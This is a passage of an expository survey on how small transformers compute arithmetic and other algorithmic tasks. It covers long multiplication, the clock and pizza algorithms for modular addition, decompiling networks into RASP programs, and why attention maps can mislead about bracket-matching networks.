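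A network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer also stalled on the middle digits, getting about 1% of answers and 80% of digits correct. Extra depth adds capacity, but the two-layer network already had enough to represent a solution. The larger network was trained on the same examples with the same loss.

Larger models and more data can help. Deng and colleagues' directly trained GPT-2 Small, which also has 12 layers, got 29% of four-digit products right. It had been pretrained on text and saw ten times as many multiplication problems. They also list results for MathGLM, a family of language models for arithmetic, which reached 80% with 100 million parameters and 95% with two billion, again without written steps. The result below 1% came from one training set-up, so the title of Bai and colleagues' paper is broader than their evidence.

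### Adding the running sum to the loss

If the failed network lacks the running sum, training it to compute the running sum should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear output $z_k^h$ to each of two second-layer heads $h$ and added its squared error to the usual language-model loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{LM}}+\lambda\cdot\frac12\sum_{h}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h-\hat c_k\right)^2.$$

In the example above, the target at $k=3$ is the digit 9 for the usual loss and 49 for the added term. With this auxiliary loss, the two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without any written steps. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, with $c_5$ last. It formed a similar attention tree, but one of its heads also used all the necessary digits at once, so the two successful procedures produced slightly different mechanisms.

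The result shows that neither the architecture nor the 80,800 problems prevented success. It also confirms a prediction made from reading the other network, which is better evidence than an explanation devised afterward. It is less clear that the distance between relevant digits caused the failure. Supplying the running sum, an intermediate result, for every digit makes the task easier by splitting a long calculation into shorter ones and by replacing a target that wraps around with one that doesn't. When the running sum rises from 49 to 50, for example, the digit drops from 9 to 0. A smoother target might help even if every relevant digit were close by. One could separate these explanations by adding a target that needs the same distant digits but gives no information about the running sum.

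### Does the difficulty come from writing numbers in a line?

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, rejects the diagnosis. Wei argues that the long-range dependency comes from writing the factors in one line and processing them with a transformer, and that it disappears when both choices change.

Wei writes two $n$-bit binary numbers as a grid in which cell $(i,j)$ holds $a_ib_j$. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the next. Each cell's update depends only on its immediate neighbours. A neural cellular automaton, which applies one small network to every cell repeatedly, learned this rule with 321 parameters. Wei trained it on numbers of two to six bits, and it was correct on every tested pair of numbers up to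 4,096 bits long. Training succeeded with all ten random seeds.

This is impressive length generalisation, but the automaton has an easier task than Bai and colleagues' transformer. The grid already contains all the partial products. Training shows the automaton the correct next state from random points in the calculation, so it never has to discover the intermediate steps. It also takes about $n+2$ steps for $n$-bit numbers, whereas a transformer must produce each digit with a fixed number of layers. Wei tested only binary numbers.

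A new layout also doesn't remove the long-range dependency from multiplication itself. For example, 3,333 × 3 is 9,999, but 3,334 × 3 is 10,002, so changing one digit of the input can change every digit of the answer. Information has to get from one end to the other in any layout. Wei's grid lets it travel one cell at a time, and Wei argues that this doesn't count as long range, so the disagreement is partly about what "long range" means.

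Wei's own comparisons show that the grid alone is not enough. Transformers trained on the same grids learned the single step perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. There is good evidence for Wei's claim, which is about the combination of layout and architecture. That evidence does not refute Bai and colleagues' account of a two-layer transformer that reads numbers in a line and must gather distant products within its two layers.

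A smaller change of format is harder to reconcile with that account. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers directly on a million four-digit problems, with answers written from the highest digit. Accuracy was 1% without spaces between the digits, and 89%, 80% and 78% for three seeds with them. The spaces put the digits further apart, so distance can't be the main obstacle here. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that each space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without having to represent the last one. They have not tested this against other explanations, such as the extra computation that more positions allow, and they ran the version without spaces only once.

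The network still learned the middle digits last, as in Bai and colleagues' experiments. To test whether it uses the carry, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the activation at the space before $c_3$ with one from a problem that had a different carry but usually the same column sum. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums usually matched, the activation might hold either the carry or the whole running sum. Either way, the test shows that the network uses something close to what Bai and colleagues' probes detected, which a probe alone could not establish.

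For at least some transformers, the difficulty goes beyond digit order. In *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention*, Baliga and Kim (2026) studied networks with a fixed number of layers and heads, where each head draws on at most a fixed number of positions. They proved that the number of written steps such a network needs grows in proportion to the length of the factors. With too few steps, its chance of writing a correct product of random factors shrinks exponentially. A related bound on predicting single middle digits holds whichever end of the number comes first. These results concern long numbers and hard attention, so they don't explain a failure at four digits with softmax attention. They also assume one token per input digit, which excludes Wei's grid of ready-made products.

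### Long multiplication in current language models

Bai and colleagues begin their study by noting that models such as GPT-4 fail at four-digit multiplication. Newer models do much better, even without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-397B, given ten examples in the prompt, reached 90.6% accuracy on four-digit products this way. A transformer can therefore learn to compute most of these products without writing out the steps. However, this result doesn't test direct training, because a large model's training data probably include a good deal of written working.

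Language models still sometimes get products wrong when they answer immediately. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), Sato asked GPT-5.2 for the integer alone and found every product correct for factors up to 126, but for 127 × 82 it gave 10,314 instead of 10,414. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak tested models from four families and predicted accuracy from a score, calculated by multiplying the total number of digits in the factors by the number of nonzero digits. Accuracy often approached zero once the score passed 100. Without zeros, two four-digit numbers score 64 and two five-digit numbers score 100.

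Written working helps a great deal but can take many tokens. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test that has since added newer models, asks each model to calculate seven products, five times each. The largest is the product of two nine-digit numbers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. In May 2025, the test had recorded no correct answers for the largest product, but its answer key then held a rounded value, so it may have marked correct answers wrong.

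## Reading the algorithm from a small network's weights

Bai and colleagues learned enough about how their multiplication network works to repair the network that failed, but did not write out the whole calculation. For smaller tasks, researchers have come much closer to a full account. One group worked out by hand how a transformer adds numbers on a circle. Another wrote software that turns a trained transformer into a program of a few lines.

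### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, the answer to $a+b$ modulo $p$ is the remainder after dividing the sum by $p$, so on a 12-hour clock 10 plus 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with $p=113$. The input is $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and the network scores each of the 113 possible answers. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it was almost perfectly accurate on the rest.

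The network represents each number by sines and cosines at a few frequencies $k$:

$$\cos(w_k a),\quad \sin(w_k a),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle, at the angle $w_k a$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network doesn't have to compute the remainder separately, because an extra $p$ adds $k$ full turns and leaves the point where it was.

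Since the network has the coordinates and not the angles, it needs the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

These identities contain products, which a linear layer cannot compute. An attention head can, because it multiplies each value by an attention weight, and in this network the weights also rise and fall as waves in $a$ and $b$. The ReLU units in the feed-forward part can supply product terms too.

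The last step compares the sum, written $s=a+b$, with every candidate answer $c$:

$$\cos(w_kc)\cos(w_ks)+\sin(w_kc)\sin(w_ks)=\cos(w_k(s-c)).$$

For any given $c$, the numbers $\cos(w_kc)$ and $\sin(w_kc)$ are constants, so the output weights can contain them. The result is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies and outputs the $c$ with the highest total.

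Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With three frequencies of equal weight, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

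Each frequency alone gives 2 the highest score, but some wrong answers score not far below it. Those wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so adding the frequencies together widens 2's lead. Combining frequencies matters more for larger moduli. With $p=113$, the right answer would score only 0.0015 above the next best with a single frequency, but about 2.4 above it with the five frequencies that the trained network uses, if they had equal weight.

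### Finding the frequencies and removing them

Nanda and colleagues found those frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves and measures the strength of each. They applied it to the embedding matrix, across the 113 input numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

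They then multiplied the last two weight matrices together to get a single matrix from the 512 feed-forward units to the 113 scores. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce this matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Each direction defines a weighted sum of the units' activations, and the algorithm predicts what that sum should be. For the cosine at $k=14$, the two largest terms were the product of the two cosines and the product of the two sines, with coefficients of 44.6 and −43.6. These are very close to what the identity requires, which is coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Across the ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

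A good fit could still describe something the network hardly uses, so they also changed the network and measured the loss:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 units by fitted wave formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the units' activations | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |

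Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so without the ten directions the network does worse than guessing. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the intact network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. These results are strong evidence about how the network gets from its feed-forward units to an answer. The evidence about how the units form the products is somewhat weaker, because 79 units did not fit the formulas well and were left unchanged.

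Knowing the mechanism also helped explain grokking, the late jump in accuracy that Zarechnev saw in trained adders. This network soon got all its training pairs right, but it failed on other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues calculated what the loss would have been at each stage if the scores had contained only the five frequencies. That loss began to fall between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary test loss stayed flat. The circular mechanism was therefore growing alongside memorised answers, and at pass 9,000 most of it was in place, although test accuracy was still low. Accuracy jumped when weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

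*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the parts of a network that start with favourable random weights come to dominate during training.

### The clock and the pizza

The same task has another circular solution. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and appeared to use the algorithm above, which they call the clock. The other learned the task even though it had constant attention, the same for every input, which meant its heads could not multiply anything.

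Their explanation, the pizza algorithm, adds the two points on the circle instead of their angles. Halfway between the points for $a$ and $b$ is

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The bracket on the right gives a direction that depends only on $a+b$, and the factor in front gives the distance from the centre, which depends on $a-b$. All pairs with the same answer therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices.

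On a 12-hour clock of radius 1 with 0 at angle 0°, the points for 10 and 3 are at 300° and 90°. Their midpoint is at 15°, about 0.26 from the centre. The midpoint of the points for 0 and 1 is also at 15°, but about 0.97 from the centre. Doubling 15° gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock, the right answer to both 10 + 3 and 0 + 1.

The doubling is the only nonlinear step, and absolute values are enough for it because

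$$|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t,$$

with an error of at most 0.17. Two ReLU units make an absolute value, as in the XOR network. Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, this gives an approximate cosine of $w_k(a+b)$, and applied to the same coordinates turned by 45° it gives the sine. The output weights then compare these with each candidate as before. The two algorithms end with different scores:

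$$\text{clock: }\cos(w_k(a+b-c)),\qquad \text{pizza: }\left|\cos\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is a weakness when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle, as 1 and 7 are on a 12-hour clock, and 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get weak scores. Other frequencies arrange the numbers differently and can make up for this. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embeddings, the network got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and all of them right with six.

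Two measures can tell the algorithms apart automatically. The first compares how a small change to each embedding affects a score. The effects should be the same in the pizza, where the embeddings enter only through their sum. Their similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the one with ordinary attention. The second measure is the share of variation in the correct answer's score that remains among pairs with the same difference $a-b$. It was 0.17 for constant attention, as the pizza formula's extra factor would suggest, and 0.85 for ordinary attention. When each circle was isolated in turn, the pizza formula also accounted for 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The clock formula accounted for 75%, but the two formulas share a factor, so this is weaker evidence against the pizza interpretation than it may seem.

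Next they mixed constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. One-layer networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Some networks near the boundary may use both, with a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. All of these networks were perfectly accurate on the validation data, so measuring accuracy could not have detected the change.

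Training also found solutions that neither algorithm describes. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those unexplained.

### A common description

Two papers from 2025, by overlapping groups, argue that the clock and the pizza are more alike than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second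 limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

Neural networks do something similar with looser groups, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. In the table for 5 + 4 modulo 7, the first frequency gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, the second to 2, 5 and 6, and the third to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three groups. The members of a group are neighbours on that frequency's circle, though they may be far apart as ordinary numbers.

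This account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that $m$ randomly chosen frequencies separate the right answer from every other by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln p-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For $p=113$ and $\delta=0.1$, four frequencies give at least an even chance, and a modulus ten times larger needs about two more. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with one hidden layer and no trained embedding are an exception that the paper cannot explain. They learn every possible frequency, and adding a layer or a trained embedding cuts the number to a handful.

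The other paper is more confrontational. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock does not occur in practice. In their account, a first-layer unit of frequency $k$ receives a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, and both waves have the same shift $\varphi$. Writing $\theta_a$ for $w_ka$,

$$\cos(\theta_a+\varphi)+\cos(\theta_b+\varphi)=\cos\varphi\,(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)-\sin\varphi\,(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b).$$

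Whatever the shifts, all the units of that frequency then depend only on the two coordinates of the sum of the two points, and these sums form the pizza's disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the networks that Zhong's group had trained. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in the units of a single frequency, in both the clock and the pizza networks.

This is good evidence that the clock network is more like the pizza network than its discoverers thought, at least at the input to the feed-forward part. It also qualifies the earlier account of how the products arise. Nanda and colleagues fitted products of waves to the units after the ReLU, whereas the 2025 papers report sums of waves before it. Both findings can be right, because applying a ReLU to a sum of waves creates product terms.

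But the two networks still differ in the gradients and scores that Zhong and colleagues measured. Whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the description includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether it stores nodes in a queue or a linked list. A description at that level fits many networks, but it would not have predicted which sums the pizza algorithm handles poorly.

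### From weights to a program

Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and it depended on somebody recognising a trigonometric identity. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) automated much of the work. Their method converts ordinary trained transformers into programs in D-RASP, a dialect of the RASP language that keeps softmax attention so that it can reproduce a transformer's calculations. This is the reverse of Tracr, which compiles RASP programs into weights.

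The method rests on a way of rewriting attention scores. An individual entry of the residual stream usually means nothing to a human reader, but symbols and positions do. Let $t_i$ be a list with a 1 for the symbol at position $i$ and 0 for every other symbol, and let $s_i$ mark the position in the same way. The residual stream starts as $Et_i+Ps_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices for symbols and positions. In the first layer, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is therefore

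$$(Et_i+Ps_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(Et_j+Ps_j).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms:

| Matrix | Rows (position $i$) | Columns (position $j$) |
|---|---|---|
| $E^\top W_Q^\top W_KE$ | Symbol | Symbol |
| $E^\top W_Q^\top W_KP$ | Symbol | Position |
| $P^\top W_Q^\top W_KE$ | Position | Symbol |
| $P^\top W_Q^\top W_KP$ | Position | Position |

The resulting matrices have one row and one column per symbol, whatever the network's width. With ten symbols and a width of 256, the first matrix is only 10 by 10, and each entry gives how strongly a position holding one symbol attends to positions holding another. The same reduction works for attention in later layers. If a first-layer head has moved symbols to new positions, its matrix $W_OW_V$ is included in the product, which stays the same size. Feed-forward parts are nonlinear and do not reduce to a matrix, so they remain as functions in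 the program.

Layer normalisation divides the whole vector by its spread, so the size of every term depends on all the others and the terms can't be separated. Huang and colleagues assume that a fixed number can replace this division with almost no effect on the output. They train the fixed numbers to keep the output close to the original and then check whether it is. They prove that if the assumption holds exactly, every transformer of the GPT-2 type has an equivalent D-RASP program.

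That program can be very large, because every route through the network gets its own variable. In a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the fourth layer needs 4 × 2,000² lines, or 16 million. The full program for one such network has 16,201,616 lines.

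Most of those lines do nothing useful. To find the ones that matter, the method replaces what one component passes to another with a constant, which carries no information about the input, and measures how much the output distribution changes. An optimiser adjusts all the connections together to keep both this change and the number of remaining connections small. The method prunes whole components first and individual routes later, so it never has to write out the 16 million lines. Afterwards it tries to replace each remaining matrix or function with a simple one from a library, such as "the two symbols are equal" or "the previous position".

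A program counts as a successful decompilation if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. To match on an input, it must make the same top prediction as the network at every position where the network was trained. For strings with 50 output symbols, the 90% threshold requires about 99.8% agreement per symbol if errors are independent. The program is compared with the network's answers rather than the correct ones, so a faithful program should reproduce the network's mistakes too.

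### A program that copies

One of the extracted programs copies a string in which no symbol occurs twice. In slightly simplified notation it is:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, k == q-1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, k == q)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
logits = project(a2)
prediction = softmax(logits + bias)
```

The first two lines label each position with the symbol just before it. The next two find the position whose label equals the current symbol and fetch the symbol there. In other words, the program finds where the current symbol occurred before and outputs whatever followed it. For the string 7 3 9, the values are:

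| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| Label `a1` | none | start | 7 | 3 | 9 | separator | 7 | 3 |
| Prediction | | | | | 7 | 3 | 9 | end |

At the separator, a special rule fetches the first symbol of the string, which is 7. At position 5 the current symbol is 7, and position 2 has the label 7, so the program outputs the 3 stored there. At position 6 it finds the label 3 at position 3 and outputs 9. At position 7 the matching label, 9, is on the separator, so there is no ordinary symbol to copy and the bias in the last line selects the end marker.

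Researchers had already found this pattern in language models, where an attention head that performs the second lookup is called an induction head. Here the method recovered both steps without anyone looking for them. The program also shows when copying must fail. In the string 7 3 7 9, both 3 and 9 carry the label 7, so the program averages them and cannot determine which comes next. Networks trained on strings where only pairs of symbols are unique learned a longer program that uses the last two symbols.

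Other programs are less like what a programmer would write. At each step, the sorting program finds the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written, rather than swapping numbers. A program for brackets nested up to four deep computes the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. It allows another opening bracket as long as the excess of opening over closing brackets is less than four times the number of start markers. There is exactly one start marker, so its proportion serves as the unit for counting, a trick that Chiang and Cholak also built into their parity network by hand.

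The program of 16,201,616 lines came from a four-layer network trained to find the most frequent symbol in a string. Pruning reduced it to three lines. These take a plain average over all positions to get each symbol's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and convert the scores to probabilities. Pruning also reduced the 56-line program from a one-layer network for the same task to an equivalent three-line program.

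### Which networks yield a program

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, the paper that introduced RASP-L, conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program. If so, networks that generalise should contain such programs. To check this prediction, Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150.

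| Type of task | Generalised to longer strings | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with many repetitions. Parity has a two-line RASP program, but the conjecture concerns more restricted languages, so this program is not a counterexample. The program needs an exact count, which can't be recovered for long strings from averages rounded to a fixed precision, as they are on a real computer.

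These results are for the best networks. For each task, Huang and colleagues tried many combinations of depth, heads, width and training settings, and kept the network that generalised best. For each network they also ran the pruning many times and chose the shortest program that passed the 90% mark. So "eight out of eight" means that they found at least one network per task that both generalised and yielded a program. To see how typical this is, they trained ten seeds of one architecture for each of the eight tasks:

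| Task | Generalised (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pair | 10 | 7 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 |

Whether a network generalises is strongly linked to whether a program can be read from its weights, but at least three networks generalised without yielding a program, and at least three did the reverse. Training can find the program for counting, but nine runs in ten did not.

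Different seeds often led to the same program. All ten networks trained on the most-frequent-symbol task gave the same program, even though pruning had left seven different sets of connections. The program doesn't specify which head or layer does each job, so networks whose components look different can still have the same program.

The link between generalisation and decompilation is partly a result of how decompilation is tested. A program has to match the network on strings of up to 150 symbols. On strings longer than 50, a network that doesn't generalise makes errors that may follow no simple rule, and a short program would have to reproduce them. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were almost perfect on short strings and poor on the longest ones. When they tested the programs only on short strings, three of the six networks could be decompiled. The other three still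 could not, which is better evidence that some networks get right answers by a method that can't be written as a short program.

Extraction can fail even when a program exists. The method decompiled networks for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep, but failed for depth 3. A short program for depth 3 exists, since it only requires changing the 4 in the depth-4 program to a 3. The depth-3 network may not use that program, or may use it in a form that the method can't extract. In this case, and in four other languages where the network generalised, fixing the layer normalisation changed the output too much. Extraction could also fail because a feed-forward part combines its inputs in a way that is hard to split up, or because the optimiser prunes a connection it should have kept. For one of the five languages, though, whose rule depends on the most recent occurrence of a symbol, theory predicts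 that no program of the relevant kind exists. The network still got every test string right, perhaps because the test strings were not designed to be difficult.

Researchers have so far applied the method only to small networks, each trained on one task. These networks used learned position vectors, as GPT-2 does, rather than the rotary encoding common in newer models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, though parts of one might.

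Matrices indexed by symbols can be informative for natural language even without a program. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied transformers made only of attention layers, whose weight matrices have one row and one column for each word in the vocabulary. They proved that if training starts from small random weights, then early in training the output matrix is close to a table of how often one word follows another in the training text, adjusted for how common the first word is overall. The other matrices combine this table with statistics on which words occur earlier in the same passage. In their experiments, the match lasted beyond the early stage that the proof covers.

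## What attention maps show and what they miss

Researchers can make an attention map from one run of the network, while decompiling a transformer takes all of its weights and a lot of computing. They usually plot the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ as a grid of lighter and darker squares. The map leaves out the vectors $W_OW_Vx_j$ that the head moves, so a dark square on a relevant word isn't an explanation, though it is easy to mistake for one.

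Those vectors can differ greatly in length. A position with weight 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. *Order in the Court* (2021), which compares methods of explaining predictions, lists accounting for the vectors' lengths as a remedy. The corrected map still doesn't show what the vectors mean.

The vector $x_j$ also contains more than the token at position $j$, because earlier layers have added to it. In Huang and colleagues' copying program, for example, the second head's map shows attention from a 7 to a 3, which makes sense only given the label that the first head put there. Attention maps also don't show the feed-forward parts.

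### A flat map that tracks nesting

Take strings with one type of bracket, and a network that must decide at each point whether a closing bracket could come next. It needs the nesting depth, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A head that takes a plain average can supply it. Let the head's values be +1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing one and 0 for a start token. After $m$ positions, including the start token, the head's output is the depth divided by $m$. For "(()" this gives:

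| Symbol | start | ( | ( | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each available position | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Sum of the values so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Head's output | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Nesting depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A positive output means that a closing bracket may follow. To recover the exact depth, the network can measure the output in units of the start token's share, $1/m$, as the extracted program for nested brackets does. Without the start token, "(" and "((" would both average +1, so the head could not distinguish them.

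The network solves the task, but its attention map has the same flat rows for every string of a given length. All the information about nesting is in the values.

### Brackets of several types

With more than one type of bracket, a model needs to know the type of the last unmatched opening bracket as well as the depth. After "[()", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "]". A conventional program would keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives, so the top is always the last unmatched bracket. Earlier researchers had described transformers with a similar attention pattern, in which each position attends to the last unmatched opening bracket. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether this pattern is typical. They call a method "myopic" if it examines one component at a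 time.

Uniform attention can handle several types too. Suppose the first layer has labelled each bracket with its type and depth. Give each type at each depth its own direction $b$, let an opening bracket have the value $b$, and let its closing partner have the value $-b$. For "[()" the values add up to

$$b_{[,1}+b_{(,2}-b_{(,2}=b_{[,1}.$$

The matched pair has cancelled, and what remains identifies the bracket still to be closed. A feed-forward part can then read its type.

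Attention need not be uniform for this to work. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first layer's vectors for an opening bracket and its closing partner, and let $q$ and $q'$ be its vectors for any two closing brackets from which the second layer might attend. Wen and colleagues' balance condition is

$$(o-c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(q-q')=0.$$

The opening bracket's score exceeds its partner's by the same amount $g$, whichever closing bracket is attending, so the softmax always gives the opening bracket $e^g$ times its partner's weight. The two contributions cancel if the partner's value vector is $-e^g$ times the opening bracket's. For instance, if the opening bracket always gets twice the weight, its partner needs a value vector twice as long in the opposite direction.

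Wen and colleagues prove that a network must satisfy this condition to make the best possible predictions at every length. They do this by inserting many matched pairs into a string. The strings "[" and "(" require different closing brackets, even after a hundred copies of "()" are added to each. If each copy had a net effect on the network's internal representation, those effects would add up and eventually outweigh the effect of the first bracket, which layer normalisation would then shrink towards zero.

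The theorem has several assumptions:

- The network has two layers, and the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth.
- Nesting has a fixed maximum depth, and the loss is squared error.
- Layer normalisation omits the constant $\epsilon$, as in Chiang and Cholak's construction for parity.
- For the condition to be necessary, every bracket must contribute something after normalisation. For it to be sufficient, the first layer's vectors must be linearly independent, and the second layer needs a six-layer feed-forward part of sufficient width.

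The condition leaves a lot of freedom because it restricts only the difference within each matched pair. With two bracket types nested up to four deep, six kinds of closing bracket leave another bracket open, and each can attend to 16 kinds of bracket. The condition leaves 56 of the resulting 96 scores free if the first layer gives each kind of bracket its own direction. A matched pair can therefore get nearly all of the attention or almost none, since its contribution cancels either way. A reader could easily mistake a dark square on such a pair for a sign that the pair is important.

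A second theorem covers networks that are only nearly optimal, but it requires a loss extremely close to the best possible. In the experiments' setting, with two bracket types and even odds of opening or closing, the permitted gap is below $16^{-N}$ for strings of length $N$, and $N$ must exceed 32, so the gap must be less than $10^{-39}$. No ordinary training run gets that close, so the evidence that trained networks have uninformative maps has to come from the experiments.

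### What trained networks do with brackets

For those experiments, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. Every transformer predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most lacked the stack-like pattern. Their attention maps changed with the seed, the learning rate and the position encoding. Networks with attention held uniform got more than 99% right, so training can also reach the flat solution.

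Wen and colleagues measured this variation by training models from 40 seeds and adding up the squared differences between their attention maps for the same string. The average was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights. When they fixed the first layer to output only type and depth, the average fell to 0.24. The maps therefore varied least in the setting the theorem describes. The theorem shows that many maps are possible there, but not that training with different seeds will find them.

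The networks did much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse. Wen and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss. It compares the network's outputs $T$ on a string $s$ with its outputs on the same symbols after a block $p$ of nested, fully matched brackets:

$$R(s)=\mathbb{E}_{p}\,\lVert T(s\mid p\,s)-T(s)\rVert^2.$$

The block should make no difference, because all its brackets are closed. Training with this penalty reduced the violations and improved length generalisation, though Wen and colleagues show the improvement only in a plot. This is a useful result from a theory of attention, but it doesn't prove that better-balanced attention caused the improvement, because the penalty acts on the outputs and directly teaches the network to ignore closed brackets.

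Neat attention maps can mislead as well. Wen and colleagues also trained networks to copy a string of brackets, with each symbol copied at its own position. This task requires nothing from any other position, because the residual stream at each position already contains the symbol to be copied. Yet in a one-layer network that got more than 90% right, the head seemed to attend only to closing brackets, and a reader could wrongly conclude that these mattered especially.

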